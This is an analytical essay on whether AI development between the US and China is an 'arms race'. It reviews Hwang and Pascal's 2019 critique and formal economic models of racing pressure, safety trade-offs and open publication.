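# Hwang and Pascal's Case Against Calling AI an Arms Race

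## What Hwang and Pascal argued in 2019

In the late 2010s, American politicians, officials and journalists began describing progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race between the United States and China. Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal, who both worked on technology policy, objected to the phrase in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in December 2019. They called the description "both wrong and counterproductive" and recommended a mix of competition and cooperation with China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reprinted the article as *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019).

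Whether Hwang and Pascal were right depends partly on what an arms race is. International relations scholars use the term for rival states that build up military power in response to each other, with no fixed end point. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union did it with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. "Development race" is a looser term for a contest in which each developer gains by being ahead of the others. It need not involve weapons, as when two drug companies pursue the same patent. AI developers could therefore be under pressure to be first even if AI is not an arms race, and much of the article depends on this distinction.

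### The debate remark and the Commission

Hwang and Pascal's argument was prompted by a televised debate among candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination, held in Atlanta on 20 November 2019. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, said that "we're in the process of potentially losing the AI arms race to China". According to VentureBeat's *Buttigieg and Yang say AI is essential to U.S. national security*, he said this was because China had access to more data and its government was spending billions of dollars to subsidize AI. A moderator also asked another candidate, Pete Buttigieg, whether he would cut military spending. He replied that if the country fell behind on AI, its most expensive new ships would become bigger targets, according to Euronews' *Read Democratic debate transcript November 20 2019* (2019). The arms-race framing treated Yang's concern about data and industrial subsidies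 and Buttigieg's concern about the navy as the same issue.

Pascal and Hwang also had a government report in mind. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the commission delivered its *Interim Report* in November 2019. Its members wrote that the United States was in "a strategic competition" centered on AI. They noted that China's total research spending had grown thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015, while the latest request for federal funding for core non-defense AI research had grown by less than 2 percent. Gizmodo described the panel as warning that the country was falling too far behind in "the AI arms race".

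Others had objected to the arms race framing before Hwang and Pascal. In March, Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) called the winner-takes-all version wrong and dangerous, and noted that Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, was using it. In April, the defense analyst Paul Scharre attacked the same narrative in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), arguing instead that countries that believe they are in a race will rush unsafe systems into use.

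Hwang had been Google's global public policy lead for AI and later directed the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Between 2009 and 2017, Pascal helped lead Asia-Pacific policy on the White House's National Security Council staff and advised the US ambassador to the United Nations, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Alex Pascal*. He then studied the geopolitics of AI as a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, according to its *Alexander Pascal*. Both men wrote as insiders and judged the arms-race framing by whether it served American interests.

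### The case against the label

Hwang and Pascal argued that AI is not a strategic weapon. They did not define the term, but it usually means a weapon that can by itself shift the balance between great powers, as nuclear missiles can. They expected AI to improve existing platforms, drones and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future, probably only incrementally. They allowed that it might do more in the long run, so their claim is a forecast about pace. The article offers no evidence for this forecast, but it can be tested against the military record since 2019.

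The Commission, writing a month earlier, saw higher military stakes. It described a possible era of "algorithmic warfare", in which the speed and accuracy of software would matter more than the size of forces. It also feared that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by letting one state track and target military assets previously safe from attack. Software that could find a rival's hidden missile launchers would be dangerous even if nobody called it a weapon. Pascal and Hwang presumably shared some of this worry, because they put nuclear command and control first on their list of subjects for talks with China and Russia.

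Their argument from the nature of the technology is better. They describe machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve by processing data, as a toolbox of statistical methods, useful for anything from recognizing objects in photographs to generating symphonies. This makes it unclear what countries would be racing toward. One country can have more warheads than another, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for a country to win at using a toolbox, or even to be "better" at it.

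Economists would call AI, as Hwang and Pascal describe it, a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. Hwang and Pascal did not use the term, but the Commission did. Its members compared themselves to Americans of the late nineteenth century trying to guess what electricity would do to war and society, yet they concluded that the country was in a strategic competition over AI. Both sides accept the premise, but it does not by itself establish Hwang and Pascal's conclusion, because a technology can be useful for nearly everything and still be very valuable to the army that masters it first. The lack of a finish line does not count against an arms race in the scholars' sense either, since no arms race has one. The toolbox argument does count against the idea that a single measure can show whether America is ahead or behind "in AI".

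Pascal and Hwang also offered an explanation for why the label had caught on. They likened AI to a Rorschach test, the inkblot in which patients see their own preoccupations. Washington was preoccupied with great-power competition, so it saw a race. Americans had worried in the same way about the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s, and about Japan's economic rise in the 1980s. They believed the anxiety over technology was a proxy for insecurity about the country's economic, military and political strength.

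This is the weakest part of the article. A belief that comes from insecurity can still be right. The two precedents also differ greatly. Japan never became the dominant power that Americans feared in the 1980s, but the Soviet Union did build a nuclear arsenal to rival the American one, even though the "missile gap" of the late 1950s turned out to be imaginary. Hwang and Pascal had also already granted in their opening paragraph that Yang and the Commission were right about China's strengths in AI and that these should cause serious concern.

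### Leading, winning and cooperating

"Leading, however, does not mean winning," Hwang and Pascal wrote. They considered American leadership in AI imperative, and superiority in the field necessary but not sufficient for it. A leader also had to shape the rules for how people use AI, spread the benefits widely and fairly, and steady a great-power rivalry that could otherwise end in catastrophe. They argued that none of this was possible without other countries, including China.

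Hwang and Pascal made two large concessions, that the United States needs superiority in AI and that it is worth spending money to outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses. If an adviser in Beijing gave China the same advice and both governments followed it, they would be building up military AI to stay ahead of each other. That is an arms race by the scholars' definition, though it covers only part of the field. Hwang and Pascal answered that military uses are one element of AI and should not dominate the country's whole approach to it. Their position is sensible, but narrower than the article's title suggests.

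Pascal and Hwang thought that a country that sees AI as an arms race needs much stronger reasons to share data and software, or to build AI with others to address common problems. They said that uses such as climate change, disaster response, pandemic prevention and the management of armed conflict already lagged behind commercial and military ones. They named no project that the framing had stopped. The Commission's report gives their worry some support, since its members favored export controls on the equipment that makes advanced chips and were considering closer visa checks on some Chinese researchers. But the members reached those positions while speaking of "strategic competition". If that milder phrase leads to the same restrictions, changing the term will do little to make cooperation easier.

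The article has three recommendations, and the authors presented them as parts of the Commission's report that had received too little attention:

- The United States should hold official talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command and control, on its other military applications and on AI safety, much as the superpowers held arms control talks in the Cold War.
- Chinese and American researchers, engineers and companies should work together on AI applications, and the two governments should discuss rules and standards, as a buffer against rising tension.
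- The two countries should lead multilateral investment in AI for problems that all countries share.

Pascal and Hwang were firmer about talks with rivals than their source was. When NSCAI's commissioners introduced their work on international cooperation, they wrote only that they were "considering possible avenues" for such discussions. *Chapter 9* of the Commission's later final report took a more competitive tone, telling the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it".

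The Cold War comparison poses another problem for Hwang and Pascal. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons during an arms race, and because of it. A government could call AI an arms race and still want all the talks that Hwang and Pascal proposed, and might even want them more.

### An argument the article does not make

The text by Pascal and Hwang that Carnegie reprinted contains no argument from diffusion, open publication or non-rivalry, although these would be natural grounds for rejecting the arms-race framing. AI researchers publish much of their work, and a published algorithm is a non-rival good, meaning that one laboratory can use it without leaving less for the next. If capabilities also spread quickly from those who first had them to everyone else, which economists call diffusion, a lead may be hard to keep and hardly worth racing for. When Pascal and Hwang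 mention shared data and software, they make nearly the opposite point, treating sharing as something that a frightened country may give up. A month earlier, the Commission had pointed out that the algorithms behind AI applications were public and that open tools were spreading ever faster, but its members counted the spread of AI capabilities among the threats.

*Competition or Cooperation?*, a short summary that the education company DeepLearning.AI published at the time, attributes three other claims to Hwang and Pascal: that the arms-race mentality comes mainly from a belief that autonomous weapons would give a decisive advantage, that a national agenda built around warfare would divert money from civilian uses, and that countries in arms races tend to escalate conflicts. None of these claims is in Carnegie's text, which attributes the mentality to American insecurity. They may come from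 a longer version in *Foreign Policy* or from the summary's writer, so they are best left out of the argument until someone finds them in Hwang and Pascal's own words. Scholars also disagree about whether arms races make war more likely. The summary's comparison with electricity, which countries did not keep to themselves, is its writer's own comment.

### Hwang's terrain strategy

Six months later Hwang published a longer paper without Pascal, *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (Hwang, 2020), through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He asked how democracies could compete with authoritarian states in machine learning, and he thought they started at a disadvantage. Authoritarian governments face few privacy laws when they collect training data. They can deploy a system without public consent and improve it with the data it produces. Surveillance also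 helps keep them in power, so they have a stronger motive to spend. His example was facial recognition. The Chinese company SenseTime gained a large amount of face data and a large testing ground from its work with the government, while American cities were banning the technology.

Hwang did not think these advantages settled the outcome, and he did not want democracies to weaken their privacy laws to catch up. He proposed a "terrain strategy" instead. How machine learning develops depends on which problems researchers work on, so a government can steer the field toward techniques that suit a democracy by funding research on problems that companies neglect.

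Some of these techniques reduce the need for real-world data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, learned at first from 30 million moves in human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. Hwang cautioned that such methods suit only some tasks and that they need more computing power in exchange for using less data. He also wanted funding for work on privacy, fairness, and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), which would make AI easier for voters to accept. His most combative proposal was to undermine the use of machine learning for social control. Researchers already knew how to fool a model with tiny changes to an image, and governments could use that knowledge to design free clothing patterns that defeat facial recognition.

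The 2020 paper is partly consistent with the 2019 article. Hwang again described machine learning as a family of distinct techniques. The strategy depends on this, since there would be nothing to steer if AI were a single thing. He attributed the phrase "arms race" to "some commentators" rather than adopting it himself. He and Pascal had called for competition as well as cooperation, and the 2020 paper could be read as the competitive half of that program.

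Other parts of Hwang's 2020 paper are harder to reconcile with the 2019 article. "To win, democracies must work to re-shape the competitive dynamics of ML," he wrote, and he ended the sentence with the aim of keeping their leadership. The earlier article had separated winning from leading. It had also treated the fear of falling behind as a proxy for American insecurity, while the 2020 paper gave that fear structural causes. None of the paper's three areas of investment involves joint research with China, and the work against social control is meant to make AI a less attractive investment for authoritarian governments. Hwang expected those governments to respond by hardening their systems, and he foresaw a "cat-and-mouse game" of attack and repair that might never end, much like the action and reaction of a naval arms race. He could hold both positions because the 2019 article disputes the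 label "arms race" and doesn't rule out the development race that the 2020 paper assumes.

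## What formal models of an AI race assume and predict

Economists and political scientists have mathematically modeled the pressure to race, which can exist whatever people call it. Their models can show what rivals would do if each gained by being ahead, and which assumptions that conclusion depends on, but they can't show that anybody is racing.

### An arms race without a finish line

The oldest of these models comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He imagined two countries with arms levels x and y, which change as follows:

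x′ = ay − mx + g

y′ = bx − ny + h

Here x′ is the rate at which the first country adds arms. The term ay is its reaction to the other country's arms, and mx is "fatigue", the slowing effect of paying for the arms it already has. The constant g is grievance, a push toward arming that does not depend on either country's arms, and it is negative if the country is content.

Suppose two identical countries each start with 20 units of arms, with a reaction rate of 0.1, a fatigue rate of 0.3 and a grievance of 10. At first each adds 2 − 6 + 10 = 6 units a year. At 50 units the sum is 5 − 15 + 10 = 0, and the build-up stops. If the two rates are swapped, so that reaction is 0.3 and fatigue is 0.1, a country with 20 units adds 14 a year, one with 50 adds 20, and one with 100 adds 30, so the build-up never stops and keeps getting faster. In general, the arms race settles if the product of the two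 fatigue rates is larger than the product of the two reaction rates (mn > ab), and is unstable if it is smaller.

A runaway race does not require hostility. Suppose the rates are still swapped but both countries are content, with a grievance of −10. If each starts with 40 units, both disarm. If each starts with 60, both build, slowly at first and then faster. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought much of what people blame on aggression is really defensiveness.

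Richardson tested the equations on the combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The equations fit best when reaction exceeded fatigue by about 0.73 a year. At that rate, spending above a base of roughly £195 million should roughly double every year, and it did, rising from £4 million in 1909 to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million in the next four years.

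That fit is striking, but it rests on only four data points, and later evidence is much weaker. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports that most surveys find limited support for stable equations of this kind in military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to follow such equations from 1962 until 1997, around the time both went nuclear. Exponential growth can also come from each country's own arms industry, without any reaction to a rival. Richardson himself called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

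Even so, the equations contain no goal or prize, and the build-up can still grow without limit, so the question of what the countries are racing toward is not an objection to the model. The doubt about what being "better" at AI would mean is a bigger problem, because x and y have to measure something.

Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the size of its rival's. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this version always settles. So in his equations, a dislike of being behind is not enough to produce a runaway race. Each side has to react to the size of the other's arsenal even when the two are level.

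### Why neither side stops alone

The countries in Richardson's model react automatically, while the players in most later models make choices. The modeler looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only its own, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this idea to two competing economies. Each one's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Suppose the multiple is 1, racing adds 10 units of capability, and slowing down for safety adds only 4. If one races while the other slows, the racer ends up 6 ahead and its rival 6 behind. If both make the same choice, neither gains on the other. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, although they would be just as secure and less exposed to accidents if both slowed down.

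This model also has no finish line. But its formula for security leaves out the harm a disaster would do, so a country in the model has no reason of its own to be careful. The conclusion is therefore close to an assumption, and a stronger case for racing pressure needs a model in which the players fear the disaster.

### Racing to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, did this in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their model has five steps:

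1. Each team has a capability, which it cannot change.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first and wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
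5. If a rival wins safely, each loser gets 1 minus its enmity. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that does not mind losing, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's safety s, its lead over the second team d, and enmity e. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. So it stays back as long as

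(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it goes exactly up to that limit, or to 1 if the limit is higher:

leader's safety = min(1, lead ÷ enmity)

This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If the lead then doubles to 0.4, the leader can be completely safe. The second team never overtakes in any of these cases, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader skimp on safety.

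Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas in the report give an average disaster risk of two thirds for two teams and five sixths for five. The risk for two teams is only one half if neither knows its own capability or the other's.

Sharing the winnings can make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to give away part of the prize if it wins. If teams pledge half the prize to causes they all value as much as their own victory, enmity counts for half as much. A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.4 then allows complete safety instead of a safety level of 0.5. Pascal and Hwang wanted the benefits of AI spread widely for the sake of American leadership, and this model adds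 safety as a reason.

But Armstrong and colleagues do assume a winner. They suppose that the first AI will be so powerful that whoever builds it wins, and everyone else has to live with that victory. If AI is a collection of tools and nobody ever wins, there is no prize and the model's conclusions no longer follow, so the objection about the finish line applies fully here.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows most clearly how much the prize matters. It models two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85. The loser of a safe race gets 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which plays the same role as enmity. If the countries are equal and the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to about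 82 percent. If a disaster is worth 0, racing is then worthwhile only when the winner's advantage is above about 0.39. Below that, self-interest is enough to keep both countries in a moratorium.

### Racing without a prize

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, took the prize out altogether. Their paper, from September 2026, has two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. While the more capable firm stays within what safety work can handle, there is no risk. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a risk of disaster that never falls, and may rise, as capability pulls further ahead of safety. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

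profit = exp(αA − βB)

at each moment. Here α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so that both firms earn more if both advance equally. Neither ever wins. Each step ahead simply pays a little more than the last.

The firms can race, or they can pace, which means advancing capability no faster than safety work. Their choice depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual risk. The table gives the results, with an example in which α is 2, β is 1 and safety work moves at half of full speed.

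| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. When both firms race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β to its rival's, so joint racing beats joint pacing if the hazard is below a cutoff of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up the full α by slowing down, so the hazard must be greater to make slowing down worthwhile.

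In the middle range, both firms would usually be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival never stops racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. It would have earned more by slowing down if the rival had been willing to pace too. A firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Even in the top range, firms may not hold back, because a leader already far beyond safety may find waiting too costly.

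Pacing is harder to sustain if rivals see a firm's models only after a delay, when the firm releases them. If firms doing safety work advance at half of full speed and the delay is a year, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth six months of full-speed progress before its rivals notice. When the hazard is low, firms race however short the delay is, and when it is high, pacing can survive any delay. In the middle range, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

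This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of capabilities increased the danger. The results differ because the teams in their model choose only once, and a team that knows its lead knows how much safety it has to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so each can respond when it sees the other speed up, and expecting that response discourages both from doing so.

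### How much faster, and why

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the size of the effect. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule sets the same research share for all three, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent.

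Gan separates two causes: the contest for commercial leadership, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, which would be true even if nobody cared about being first. Gan removes the causes in both possible orders and averages the results. On that average, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. The result shows how strong the contest must be if labs race that fast, but it isn't evidence that they do.

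### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an online experiment in which pairs of paid volunteers played rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Each player earned 2 units if both chose unsafe development and 1 unit if both chose safe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units but risked losing everything. That risk rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

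The main analysis, published in July 2026, covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held. People did not choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

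The finding in the title came from later, exploratory analysis. Among players who had just seen both sides choose safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and barely so (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the relationship went, if anything, the other way. The rival's last move was a much better predictor, with the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubling if that move was unsafe. So the experiment is better evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves than that falling behind makes them reckless. It had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Its 100-unit prize also gave it the kind of finish line that Pascal and Hwang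 could not find in AI.

### What this means for the 2019 article

Fudenberg and Koh's model provides the strongest case against Pascal and Hwang. Like Pascal and Hwang, they don't equate leading with winning, but the firms in their model still race when the risk is low. Pressure to race therefore requires only a continuing benefit from being ahead, not a weapon or an endpoint.

The models do not answer the argument that AI is too varied to rank countries by. All the AI race models above treat capability as a single number. If one country is ahead in language models and another in drones, a "lead of 0.2" has no clear meaning. The models also cannot test the claim that AI is not a strategic weapon, because that claim concerns the numbers that go into the equations. If AI improved armies only slightly, α and β would both be small. In the example above, assuming a constant risk, halving α and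 β halves both cutoffs, so a smaller danger is enough to make pacing possible. If a forecast of slow military progress proved correct, the race would be weaker but would still exist.

The models give some support to Pascal and Hwang's claim that the arms race framing is counterproductive. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm should race if it expects its rival to race, but may do better to hold back if it expects the rival to hold back. If governments behave similarly, telling the public and the rival that an arms race is under way could help cause one, and official talks could help prevent it. None of these papers tests whether such statements or talks have these effects.

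It is also uncertain how far a model of firms applies to governments. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". A government should care about more than lost profits in a disaster, which favors pacing. But it can hide a military program for years, and no common regulator oversees it and its rivals. Security is also closer to a zero-sum game than business is, so β may be nearly as large as α. Raising β from 1 to 1.9 in the example, again with a constant risk, reduces the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05, because two countries that race side by side gain almost nothing by it. The upper cutoff stays at 1. Between such rivals, either mutual restraint or an all-out race could sustain itself over nearly the whole range of risk below the upper cutoff.

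## Whether open research and fast diffusion remove the race

In every model of an AI race above, each side has a capability of its own that can put it ahead of its rival. That assumption looks doubtful because AI researchers publish much of their work. This gives critics of the arms-race framing an argument that Hwang and Pascal did not use.

Algorithms and model weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training a model, are non-rival goods. Once they are public, one country's progress in AI can make another more capable too, whereas a warship serves only the navy that owns it.

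### The stag hunt

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), who both teach at the University of Hong Kong, apply this argument to the United States and China. In their account, a race is typically over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. They think AI models are different. A developer can shut people out, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one person's use of a model does not stop another's. Anyone can run the models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek releases under open-source licenses.

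Babic and Wong therefore compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 3, a rabbit is worth 2 and an empty bag is worth 0. Each hunter does best by hunting the same animal as the other, so hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, but both hunters prefer the stag. With these numbers, a hunter should go after the stag only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to join in, so cooperation depends heavily on trust. For Babic and Wong, the stag represents both commercial development that benefits the two countries and the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

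Non-rivalry alone does not make AI a stag hunt. Owners can withhold some non-rival goods, which economists usually call club goods. Whether a game is a stag hunt depends on the order of its payoffs. Suppose a hunter who deserts while the other waits for the stag gets 4 instead of 2, because it is now the stronger of the two. Deserting is then better whatever the other does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two economies in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. A new method of breaking codes could have payoffs like these. Any number of states can use the method, so it is non-rival, but the first state to have it gains an advantage because it alone can read its rivals' messages.

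Babic and Wong may still be right about the game. In the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can end up either racing or pacing, just as the hunters can end up with rabbits or a stag. But that result comes from a shared danger large enough to make mutual restraint worthwhile, and the model treats each firm's capability as entirely its own.

### What spreads and what does not

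Published algorithms and weights can spread to anyone, but using them takes chips, electricity and engineers' time, which cannot be copied. A chip training a model in a Texas data center cannot train another in Shanghai at the same time. Babic and Wong partly accept this, since they note that each additional user of a model requires more energy.

Governments can also control chips more easily than ideas, and neither side in the dispute over selling them to China treats them as something everybody can share. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China for a 25 percent fee on all sales, and critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong defend such sales, arguing that they make electronics cheaper for American households and give Washington leverage over countries that depend on its technology.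 They also quote the historian Chris Miller, who thinks export controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking.

Open algorithms may even make chips more important. If two labs know the same methods, the one with more computing power can train the stronger model. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that a race is likely to be more decisive if progress comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, and less decisive if researchers are unsure which algorithms will work. Publishing an algorithm that works could therefore remove the advantage of being the only lab that knows it, while increasing the advantage of having more computing power.

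Unreleased models are different because their owners could easily copy them but can choose not to share them. Before anyone outside a lab can use a new model, the lab's researchers can use it to help build the next one. In 2022, Emery and colleagues already saw the norm of openness weakening, citing OpenAI's decision not to publish the source code of its language model GPT-3.

### If every lab published everything

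In one version of Gan's model, every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, so all labs work from the same frontier. The labs then slow to the pace that is best for them as a group.

To see why, consider how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it lowers this total by at least 8.3 percentage points. That threshold has three parts:

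- 0.25 points come from impatience, because the lab prefers to have its profits sooner.
- 0.5 points arise because each of the three labs bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership.

Publication removes the contest, because a discovery brings every lab's arrival forward by the same amount and leaves each with a one-in-three chance of winning. It also removes the 0.5 points, which arise because a lab that speeds up in private gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the added danger. When findings are public, one lab's work moves the shared frontier only a third as far as if all three labs had sped up, so the benefit shrinks along with the danger. The lab then weighs benefit against danger as the whole industry would, and only the 0.25 points for impatience remain.

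The table shows how much this matters in Gan's calibration, along with some smaller changes that diffusion might bring.

| Version of the model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing with private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with the contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
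| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, private findings, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs publishing everything at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule on research gives the same 69 months and 6 percent risk. If each lab also spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 percent, the risk under that rule would be about 4 percent.

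These figures depend on the same illustrative inputs as Gan's other results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the coordinated labs spend 0.72 percent of their computing power on capability research, and Gan's formula for arrival dates gives about 48 months. The labs slow down so much partly because the model leaves out revenue from customers along the way and assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing while they wait. Publishing everything removes the labs' incentive to get ahead of each other, but without that growth in safety knowledge they would still have no reason to slow down, because waiting would only prolong the danger.

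Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal. Labs may publish late, which gives them a head start. They may keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Even a short delay could matter. In the calibration, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a six-month lead raises those odds by 57 percent. Publication would also need to be enforced, since a lab that secretly held back a discovery could get ahead of the labs that shared theirs.

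The omission of foreign rivals matters most for Hwang and Pascal's subject, because the labs in Gan's model are all in one country. If American labs shared everything with each other and nothing with China, they might stop racing each other while the two countries went on racing. If they published to the whole world and Chinese labs did not reciprocate, China would have both countries' discoveries and the United States only its own. The result would extend to the two countries only if both published everything, and the model doesn't cover how they might come to trust each other to do so.

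### When labs share only some of their work

Partial openness can make a race either safer or more dangerous. It could make the contest less decisive, for example by letting customers switch to a copy soon after the original appears. In the table, halving decisiveness cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But open research could also let another lab reach the frontier, and adding a fourth lab raises the chance to 81 percent. It may also narrow the gap between the leading lab and its rivals, which reduces safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

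Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study several of these effects together. They keep the trade-off between safety and performance from Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the state with the better performance no longer wins for certain. The 2022 draft gives the formula for two competitors:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × performance lead))

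Performance is capability minus safety, as before, and m is decisiveness. With a performance lead of 0.1, a competitor wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 88 percent of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. As m approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches 50 percent regardless of performance. Reducing safety then gains nothing, so both sides choose complete safety.

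Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities.

A fairly ordinary race may count as "highly decisive". In one simulation in the 2022 draft, with capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous case once decisiveness, m, exceeds about 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives only a 65 percent chance of winning. If computing power largely determines who wins, AI could easily exceed that level, although nobody has measured m for a real race.

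Diffusion also gives capable systems to developers who are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find in their draft that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. They reason that losers tend to be the weaker competitors, who take more risks to catch up, and that each side has an incentive to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. Releasing a model adds to this problem if people can modify it to do harm, because its developer cannot take it back.

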